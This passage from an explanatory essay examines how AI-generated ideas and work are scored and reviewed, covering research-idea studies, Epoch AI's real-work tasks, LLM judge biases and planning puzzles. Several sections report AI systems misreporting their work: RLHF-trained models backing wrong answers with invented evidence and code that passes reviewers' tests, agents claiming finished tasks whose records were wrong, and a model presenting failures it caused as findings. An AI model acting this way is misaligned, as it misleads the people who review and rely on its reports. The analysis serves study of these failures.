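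Lu and colleagues sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to Amazon's website. Half saw the usual list of search filters, and half saw a shorter list without the less relevant ones. The shorter list led to more purchases, 414 against 403. It also increased purchases in a parallel test on two million real customers.

That is encouraging, but a coin toss would also get the direction of a single test right half the time. The paper reports the difference in purchases as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. But a standard comparison of 414 and 403 purchases out of 500 each gives a p-value of about 0.37, so a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The simulated shoppers also made only 1.4 searches per session, while real shoppers made 6.4. Lu and colleagues present their system as a way to try out designs before a test on real users, not as a replacement for the test.

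Simulated users may be most useful for making tests on real people smaller. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, combined real responses with predictions for a larger group of people. In its basic form, their estimate of the average response is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F − f)

Here Ȳ is the average real response in the tested group, f is the average prediction for the same people, and F is the average prediction for the larger group. If the model rates everything half a point too high, the error raises F and f equally and cancels out. The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track real responses, and it falls towards zero if the predictions are useless.

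The researchers tried this on people's ratings of films, jokes, music and books, using three models from the French company Mistral. The best versions needed up to 30% fewer real people to detect a difference between two items. A simpler method, which used only the model's guess about which item people would prefer, helped with films but could make the test worse with jokes, where the guesses were less accurate. None of these were live product tests, but the approach has an advantage over replacing users altogether because the real responses limit the damage from bad predictions.

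### Scoring the gym backlog with RICE

Many product teams put their predictions into a formula called RICE, popularized by the software company Intercom:

RICE score = reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort

Reach is the number of people a change will affect in a given period, such as a quarter. Impact is how much it will help each of them, commonly on a scale from 0.25 for minimal to 3 for massive. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1, and effort is usually measured in person-months.

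Suppose the model that wrote the gym backlog uses its own guesses to score two of the items. The company then counts failed payments in its billing records, runs an A/B test of each item and recalculates the scores. All the inputs in this example are invented.

| Item | Inputs | Reach | Impact | Confidence | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class recommendations | Guessed | 8,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 1,600 |
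| Payment retries | Guessed | 600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 150 |
| Class recommendations | Measured | 8,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 500 |
| Payment retries | Measured | 900 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2,700 |

Recommendations score more than ten times as high as retries when the scores use the guesses, but retries score more than five times as high as recommendations when they use the measurements. The arithmetic is right both times, so someone who checked only the multiplication would approve either ranking.

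The impact figures matter most here. Correcting only the reach of the retries would raise their score from 150 to 225, still far behind recommendations. Correcting only the two impact figures would give recommendations 400 and retries 900, reversing their order. Impact is also the input that can be learned only from users' behaviour. If the billing records showed 900 failed payments but nearly all the cards had expired, retries might have an impact of only 0.25. They would then score 225, and recommendations would rightly stay ahead at 500.

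Knowing the base rate would make the model's confidence more realistic but wouldn't improve its ranking. If only 10% of ideas succeed, a confidence of 0.8 for untested recommendations looks far too high. But using 0.1 for both items would give scores of 200 and 30, which leaves them in the same order.

The company may not be able to measure everything it wants to know. Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each half of a test,

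n = 16σ² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the measure. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p).

Suppose the gym has 8,000 members and loses 1,000 of them in a quarter, 600 because of failed payments. If recommendations kept 40 of the other 400, the loss rate would fall from 12.5% to 12%, and detecting that change would take 70,000 members in each test group. Retries affect only the 900 members whose payments fail. If retries saved 200 of the 600, the loss rate among those 900 would fall from 67% to 44%, and detecting that would take only 72 members in each test group.

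A confidence of 1 is therefore generous for the recommendations, because a test on 8,000 members could not distinguish a small benefit from none. The test could probably rule out a very large benefit, though, and the recommendations' impact would have to rise from 0.25 to more than 1.35 for them to overtake retries.

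## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

Researchers, like product teams, usually have to choose a project from its description, and it can take months of work to learn whether they chose well. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid other researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already scored, some written by people and some by a language model. A new panel then scored the results. The model's ideas had scored higher than the human ideas before they were carried out, but they lost that lead afterward.

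### Ideas from 49 experts and one agent

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The team asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to write one idea each within ten days. Each writer received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as mathematics, coding or social bias. The proposals followed a template that included a step-by-step experiment plan.

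The AI-generated ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, the agent searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, and removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200. It then compared the ideas in pairs over five rounds and ranked them by how often they won. The researchers took 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas, and the first author picked a second set of 49 by hand from its output. A model rewrote all the proposals, including the human ones, in one style so that the prose would not reveal who wrote them.

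On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers rated the agent's top-ranked ideas as more novel than the experts' (5.6 against 4.9) and roughly as likely to work. The experts may not have offered their best ideas, though. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts ranked the idea they submitted in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

### A hundred hours per idea

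For the second study, researchers named the topics they preferred, and each received a random idea from one of those topics. They were not told whether a person or the agent had written it. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished. One project ended because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 participants left for personal reasons. The finished projects covered 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

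Participants spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Four or five reviewers, who did not know where the idea came from, then scored each project. The table gives the average scores, counting each idea once.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
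|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, reviewers scored effectiveness by predicting how well the method would work. Afterwards, they judged the results. The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on all four measures, with a corrected p-value of 0.003 for effectiveness. A stricter second panel would have marked both groups down, and the overall score of the human ideas did fall by 0.6. Comparing the two falls accounts for this possibility.

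After execution, human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on every measure, but none of the differences is significant when each idea counts once (for effectiveness, p = 0.27). Si and colleagues also counted each of the 181 reviews separately, which made the human lead significant on every measure except novelty. That analysis overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their initial lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

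On the review form, an effectiveness score of 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, 5 meant mixed results, and 3 meant hardly any improvement. An overall score of 4 meant rejection by a major conference, so the average project in both groups scored too low to be published at one. This is not very surprising, since few product ideas succeed in A/B tests.

The participants seem to have treated human and AI ideas alike. Reviewers gave the two sets of projects nearly the same marks for following the original plan (6.5 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas) and for code quality. People working on human ideas spent longer, 113 hours against 94, which may have helped those projects a little, but they also knew their topics less well.

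### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers of the original proposals often scored them assuming the method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea for reducing bias would make "a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference" if the experiments succeeded, but admitted this was hard to predict. Once the ideas had been carried out, nearly all the reviewers took the results into account. An AI-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

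Reviewers who read the finished papers also noticed weaknesses in the plans. They objected that a method used too much computing power, that the researchers had compared it only with the simplest alternatives, or that they had measured success differently from everyone else. A careful reader could have raised most of these objections from the proposal, but according to Si and colleagues, reviewers almost entirely overlooked such problems at that stage.

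Other faults could be found only by looking up the details. One AI proposal called for tests on a nonexistent dataset of ethical dilemmas. Another, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", named two real datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed.

Under the same proposal, native speakers and cultural experts would judge the model's output, and a reviewer called this plan a possible "major contribution". The person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the output by hand. Human evaluation was replaced like this in six AI ideas and no human ideas. These replacements explain little of the gap, because the AI ideas' effectiveness scores still fell by 1.92 points when the researchers excluded those six.

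Reviewers considered more factors after execution for both AI and human ideas, so this alone can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. The AI proposals must have had more hidden weaknesses, or the first reviewers must have overrated the written proposals. The AI proposals were about 30% longer than the human proposals, and the extra detail may have made them look better prepared. Experts who have run similar experiments may also drop unworkable ideas before writing them down.

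### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Choosing the highest-scoring ideas from many candidates can also produce a fall like this, even if the AI's ideas have no special flaw. A score reflects an idea's quality and some luck, such as a generous reviewer or an attractive detail that turns out not to matter. The highest-scoring idea out of 200 is probably better than average, but probably also lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over into the results.

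To calculate the size of the effect, put scores and quality in standard units, meaning the number of standard deviations above the average candidate. If both follow normal distributions and are linked in the usual linear way, then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × e

where r is the correlation between score and quality, and e stands for everything about quality that the score misses. Since e averages zero whatever the score,

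expected quality = r × score

The top idea is as good as it looks when r = 1 and no better than an idea picked at random when r = 0.

Suppose an agent writes 200 ideas whose scores and true quality both average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The best score out of 200 is typically about 2.75 standard deviations above average, or 7.75. If the correlation r between score and true quality is 0.4, that idea's expected quality is 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.1 standard deviations above average, or 6.1. Its score will therefore fall by about 1.65 points on average once the idea is carried out.

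Now suppose a person writes only one idea, of the same average quality, and submits it. Its expected score and expected quality are both 5, so on average its score does not fall when the idea is carried out. The agent's chosen idea is still better by 1.1 points, so selecting it was worthwhile, but its initial score overstated its quality. Someone who compared only the two drops in score might wrongly conclude that the agent is bad at research.

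In the execution study, the correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With so few ideas, the 95% intervals are very wide, from about −0.25 to 0.54 for AI ideas and from −0.44 to 0.47 for human ideas. The later scores also contain some luck, which makes the early scores' correlation with true quality look weaker than it is. Still, if 0.17 were right, an idea that scored two standard deviations above the average AI idea before execution would, on average, score only about a third of a standard deviation above it afterward.

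### How much selection explains here

The conditions for this effect were partly present. The agent kept 4 to 11 of about 200 ideas per topic, while each expert submitted one. But the agent's ranker chose the ideas and human reviewers scored them later, so an idea that ranked high by luck would get higher scores from the reviewers only if they made the same mistake as the ranker.

The ranker and the reviewers don't seem to have agreed much. Si and colleagues tested whether the ranker could tell the ideas reviewers had placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. It was right 53.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. A ranker that barely picks out what reviewers like can't inflate their scores by much. It might have done better on all 200 candidates, which probably varied more in quality, and it had picked the accepted paper in 71% of pairs when the researchers tried it on conference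 submissions. Selection could have inflated scores more in the set the first author picked by hand, because an expert in the field may share the reviewers' tastes. Those ideas scored slightly higher on every measure.

Luck in which ideas were carried out could also explain part of the AI ideas' larger drop in score. The two full sets of AI ideas averaged 5.48 and 5.57 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that people carried out averaged 6.00. The full set of human ideas averaged 5.10, and the 19 that people carried out averaged 4.83. If those differences came entirely from generous or harsh reviewers, a second panel reading the same proposals would have scored the 24 AI ideas about half a point lower and the 19 human ideas about a quarter of a point higher. That would account for 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell more than the human ideas.

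This second kind of luck leaves at least a point unexplained, and selection is unlikely to explain all of that remainder because the ranker agreed only weakly with reviewers. Reviewers probably overrated something about the model's proposals. The preference training described earlier may be the reason, since it teaches a model to write what judges approve of, but the study did not test this.

### What newer models propose

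The size of the gap was measured with a model from 2024. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and newer models produce. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that it had probably built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked each for a new idea. They also used one of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, to sort all the human and AI ideas by motivation and method.

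Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI-generated ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. This resembles the business advice in which models kept recommending differentiation. A single proposal to connect two fields looks sensible, and the pattern becomes visible only across hundreds of proposals. The model that sorted the ideas rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones.

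The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the prompt included several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. Nobody carried out the models' ideas, so the results don't show whether an idea that connects two fields is less likely to work.

The human ideas also had the benefit of hindsight, because they came from finished papers. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight research ideas changed during the work. In every case, the decisive change affected one part of the idea and came from a particular result or paper. One project aimed to train a model to turn tables into sentences using only a few hundred examples. The researchers realised that a model could easily learn to copy words from the table with so few examples, but not to write fluently. They kept the copying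 mechanism and replaced the rest with a language model that could already write.

A reader who sees only the final text can't tell which parts of an idea have survived an experiment. Li and Chen also ran a blind test on 26 pairs, each containing the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge couldn't have known that because nobody had tried them. An untested plan could evidently read better than one that people had revised using evidence.

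### Learning from experiments

If ideas improve through experiments, a model might learn to propose better ones from experimental results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to suggest changes to the way small language models are built and trained. Each experiment trains a small model from scratch with the suggested change, and the gain is

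gain = loss with the standard recipe − loss with the change

where both losses are measured on text the model has not seen. A positive gain means that the change helped.

Reinforcement learning requires feedback on many suggestions. The researchers estimate that running 25,600 of them would take more than a million GPU hours and cost over $16 million. They therefore used a second language model as a world model of the experiments. It predicted each suggestion's gain from the records of 100 real experiments, and the researchers rewarded the first model mainly for high predictions.

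Training against a predictor creates the same problem as picking the best-looking idea. On average,

real gain = predicted gain + prediction error

where the error is negative for suggestions that the predictor overrates. Training raises the predicted gain, and one way to raise it is to find more suggestions of that kind. Lin and colleagues countered this by regularly running the suggestions with the highest predicted gains and adding the measured results to the predictor's records. When they left the records unchanged, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

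The trained model was built on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They tested it on tasks it had not seen, some involving ordinary language models and others involving diffusion models, which gradually refine a whole passage. The table shows the average measured gain and the share of suggestions that made results worse. The two kinds of task use different units, so only gains in the same column are comparable.

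| Source of suggestions | Ordinary models, gain | Made worse | Diffusion models, gain | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4% | −4.2 | 59.7% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 2.0 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 experiment records | 6.2 | 29.6% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39.2% | 7.1 | 7.6% |

When GPT-6-sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, had no records to consult, over half of its suggestions for ordinary models did harm. Giving it the records reduced that share considerably, so part of the problem was missing facts. Training raised Qwen's average gain well above GPT-6-sol's. But in direct comparisons on ordinary models, the trained model beat GPT-6-sol with records only 52% of the time, so its lead there must come from the size of its wins rather than their frequency. On diffusion models, it won 72% of the time.

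These experiments produce a number that a computer can measure without waiting for people to react. A product team could apply the same principle by testing the ideas it is most confident about and using the results in its next forecasts, but it would collect records much more slowly. The gym company might need a billing cycle or more for each record, and far longer for a hundred.

### Scientists' growing backlog

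Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running physical experiments or collecting data.

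The scientists still found AI useful. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that those who saved time saved just under seven hours a week on average. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of these scientists spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. How hard it is to check depends on the field, since a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

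The survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs to grow. It relies on self-reports from scientists recruited through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. A backlog could also grow because money for experiments ran short. But AI does supply some of the ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that scientists exploring new directions often asked it what to investigate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

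The survey also did not measure whether the waiting hypotheses were good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of them seemed worth considering, which is a judgment of plausibility. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the backlog may be fairly obvious next steps.

A longer list is useful only if someone can pick out the good ideas. The best score out of 20 candidates is typically 1.87 standard deviations above average, and the best out of 200 is 2.75. If scores correlate with quality at 0.5, choosing from the longer list raises the expected quality of the top-scoring idea by 0.44 standard deviations. If the correlation is only 0.17, reading ten times as many ideas raises it by 0.15.

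Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help scientists choose hypotheses by scoring them on feasibility, novelty and expected value. That would help if the scores predicted experimental results better than the reviewers' scores did in 2025. A laboratory could check this by recording the scores before each experiment and comparing them with the results. It would also need to test a few low-scoring hypotheses to learn whether it was wrongly rejecting good ones.

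## Open-ended work graded by hand

A laboratory can eventually test its hypotheses, but most office work is judged by someone who reads the report or looks at the chart and decides whether it is good enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, judged AI models this way by giving them its own work and marking the results against the standard it expects of its staff. In November 2026 it published Hong's report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which none of the six recent models tested met that standard on any task.

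### The tasks and the marks

Epoch had published a first round in October. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe it in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centers
- designing research projects

Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

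Epoch graded the work against a rubric, a list of the things it would look for if an employee had done the task. A model's score is the share of those items its work met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model.

The table compares the leading models' average scores with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Another issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's record score on the index, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it.

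| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

In November, two models with about the same index score were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. One likely reason is that benchmarks mostly contain work that is easy to grade. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A product owner choosing a model to draft backlogs would therefore learn little from a small difference in index scores.

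The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In October, each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, and a second attempt might have gone differently. With so few tasks, a model would fall about 18 points behind if it lost half the marks on four tasks that the other model got entirely right.

Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so the result that no model met the standard on any task is also less damning than it sounds. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Tasks selected this way will always be mainly ones that models can't yet do. In November, two Claude models also reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor in analysing a data center, which is a lower bar than the one for employees.

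### Why a high score can still be a failed task

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October round if a person had submitted it. The arithmetic of rubrics helps to explain how a model can average 65% or even 82% and still fail everything. Suppose a task has k items and the model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

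chance of meeting every item = pᵏ

If a model meets each of ten rubric items independently with probability p, its chance of meeting all ten is p^10. This is 14% when p is 0.82 and about 1% when p is 0.65. The model would need to meet each item 93% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. The formula is only a rough guide because real rubric items aren't independent, and the last ones a model fails are often the hardest.

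AA-Briefcase, a larger benchmark, shows the same pattern. It gives models projects that would take several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5, an older model, met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

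Clients sometimes accept imperfect work. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, uses real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the highest automation rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, and that Fable 5 scored highest. Later models have probably scored higher.

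These evaluators can also compare the model's work with a professional's version of the same job. Most people who review a model's work, such as a product owner reading a backlog it wrote, don't have that advantage.

### The faults that kept coming back

In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

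In one example of a missed finding from the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The percentage was accurate and might well have interested a reader who saw only the report. Someone would have had to check the settings to discover that GPT-6 Astra had caused the failures.

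Other faults are visible to anyone who knows what good work looks like. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but it drew a chart crammed with information. One of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment. The extra detail made Fable's chart worse, much as invented business rules can make a user story worse.

A separate Epoch experiment bears on the reused ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, even with thousands of dollars of computing time for experiments. These results are early and cover only one technique, and 15% is still an improvement. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise" if asked whether it can do such research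 alone.

The models' reliance on old ideas is unlikely to reflect a general inability to find new ones. In the same month as Epoch's second round, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip" (Hall and Myers 2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*). In mathematics, a first attempt can be recognized as wrong because the proof fails. A model designing a study or a chart gets no such signal, so whether it tries again depends on its own assessment of the first attempt. If it rates its own version above a better one, it will usually stop too early.

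### Approval without correctness

A person who reviews a model's work before anyone uses it should catch some of these faults. But the preference training described earlier rewards answers that judges approve of, and there are several ways to win more approval. Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects each answer:

approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Here a is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers the reviewer accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers the reviewer accepts. Training can increase approval by raising a, which is the goal. It can also make correct answers clearer, which raises t, or lead the reviewer to accept more wrong answers, which raises f. The approval figure alone doesn't show which of the three has changed.

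Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the reviewer accepts 60% of them, the rate rises to 75%. The model is no more accurate than before, and an accepted answer is now less likely to be correct (60%, down from 69%).

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual form of preference training. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. They judged answers from before and after the training. After training, the models convinced people more often but did not get more answers right. The rate at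 which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests the reviewers thought of.

Those figures are now weak evidence. Researchers who later reviewed the study's code reported that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they did not find the effect. They still accepted that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The formula shows why that incentive exists, but how strongly it affects current models is still unknown, and this experiment can't settle it.

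Review can fail even when training has not made errors more convincing, because the reviewer may not look at the part that is wrong. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* uses a program to check whether agents have completed office tasks that involve several apps. Zapier, which sells automation software, analysed the failures of some older models. In 72% of the failures of Anthropic's Opus, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's, the agent reported that it had finished the job although the records in the apps were wrong. A manager who read only the agent's report would have mistaken most of these failures for finished work.

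For the same reason, a longer review of the gym backlog wouldn't help much unless the product owner also opened the billing data.

### Language models as reviewers

A second model could review the work instead, and it could check everything. But model judges have their own biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

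Each judge read a question and two answers, one of which the dataset marked as better, and chose between them. The researchers then changed something that should not affect the choice, such as the order of the answers or the emotional tone of one of them. Because a judge sometimes changes its mind even when it receives the same prompt again, they subtracted those changes:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by simply asking again

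If a judge reverses 25 of 100 verdicts after the alteration and 4 of 100 when asked again, the excess is 21 points. The researchers call a judge biased if the excess is clearly above 5 points.

Older judge models often preferred an answer because of its position, but this bias has almost disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 in those from 2026. The newer judges also showed no clear bias towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred or that a famous model had supposedly written.

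Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed the five newer judges' verdicts, as did adding a made-up citation to the better answer. Padding the better answer with extra words made all five less likely to choose it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers. On questions with a definite answer, the newer judges picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time before any alteration, and 77% to 84% of the time on average afterwards.

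Some of these reactions may be reasonable. An angry rewrite can make an explanation less clear, and a judge is arguably right to distrust an invented source. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that only tests with real citations and equally clear rewrites could separate bias from good judgment.

The reassuring results on option order may not extend to backlogs either. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In most of the tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. If ordinary judges behave the same way, order will matter most when the choice is close. That would fit the results for A/B tests, where Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a 2026 model, often changed its answer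 when two web pages swapped places. The choice between two sensible backlogs for an unfamiliar company is likely to be close too.

At the median, the ordinary 2026 judges cost 37 times as much as the cheaper ones. But a team that switches to the cheaper judges may see position bias return, because all eight of them had it. Asking twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaging the two probabilities removes this bias. Doing so doubles the cost, which is still small.

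Neither method solves the problem of models favouring their own work. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this self-preference in model judges, but did not test for it themselves. Epoch's results suggest that recent models still show it when they do research. One explanation is that a model recognises its own style and rates it more highly. A simpler one is that it misses the same problems when it reviews as when it writes. If GPT-6 Astra failed to detect that its token budget was too low when it ran the experiment, it may also fail to detect this when it rereads the report.

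Using a different model as the judge should remove any bias toward a familiar style, but it may not remove errors that the models share. The ordinary and cheaper judges tended to go wrong on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between how easily a prompt misled one kind and how easily it misled the other. A second model's judgment may therefore add much less than it seems to.

### How far clear criteria help

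Reviewers may fail partly because they have only a vague idea of what to look for, and clear criteria can make both people and models more reliable. Epoch's rubric turned "is this good enough for us?" into a list of items that someone could mark one by one, and a shared codebook brought a model's grading of user stories closer to people's. Criteria also direct attention to things a reader would otherwise skip. Anyone checking the pilot experiment against the criterion "no run ended because it ran out of tokens" would have found the mistake in minutes.

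General criteria help much less. Every judge in the bias study already had instructions to compare the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore their order and length. The researchers also asked the cheaper judges about each quality separately and averaged the results. One of these eight judges became less biased and six became more biased, most of them slightly. The average excess across all eight hardly changed, from 11.1 points with a single question to 11.5 with six.

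Whether a criterion helps depends on whether it refers to something the reviewer can look up. For the gym backlog, the criteria might look like this:

| Question about an item | Possible criterion | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well written? | It names a user, a feature and a reason | The item |
| Does it fit the other items? | No other item asks for the same thing | The whole backlog |
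| Can the team build it? | The payment provider allows automatic retries | The provider's documentation |
| Do users need it? | Failed payments cost the company many subscribers | The billing data |
| Does it belong at this place? | It will keep more subscribers per week of work than the items below it | The results of building the items |

Most teams could have a person or a model apply the first four criteria today. The fourth would have exposed the mistake in the gym backlog if the reviewer had opened the billing data. Its wording matters because a model can satisfy "gives evidence that users need the feature" by writing a convincing sentence about evidence, whereas "links to the figures in the billing system" is harder to fake.

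The fifth criterion is as clear as the others, but reviewers can't apply it until the work is done. Before then, they can only predict the answer, which even experts do badly.

Criteria also cover only the faults that someone anticipated. Epoch can add a line about token budgets now that it has seen a model get one wrong, and a team that records its models' mistakes will gradually improve its checklist. But a checklist for individual items can't show that the best item is missing from the backlog. The missing item might be, for example, a message asking members with expired cards for new details.

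Hall and Myers found a similar divide when they compared research plans from the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Methods textbooks give plenty of criteria for designing a study well, but much less guidance on which question is worth two years of work. A product team faces the same difficulty when it decides what goes at the top of the backlog.

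## Planning puzzles with written rules

A team can check the order of a backlog only by building the items, but a program can immediately check a plan for a puzzle whose rules are all written down. AI researchers call solving such puzzles classical planning. Language models used to do so badly at it that several researchers concluded they couldn't plan at all. In 2026, one model solved slightly more of these puzzles than the best dedicated planning programs. Unlike the taxi models, which had to learn their map from example routes, a model solving these puzzles gets the rules in its prompt, so missing facts can't explain a bad plan.

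### Three blocks and a checker

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, some actions and a goal. The state is the set of facts that are true at the moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. If s is the current state, an action a is possible only when s contains all of its preconditions, and it then produces the new state

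s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(a) the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks around a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
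|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
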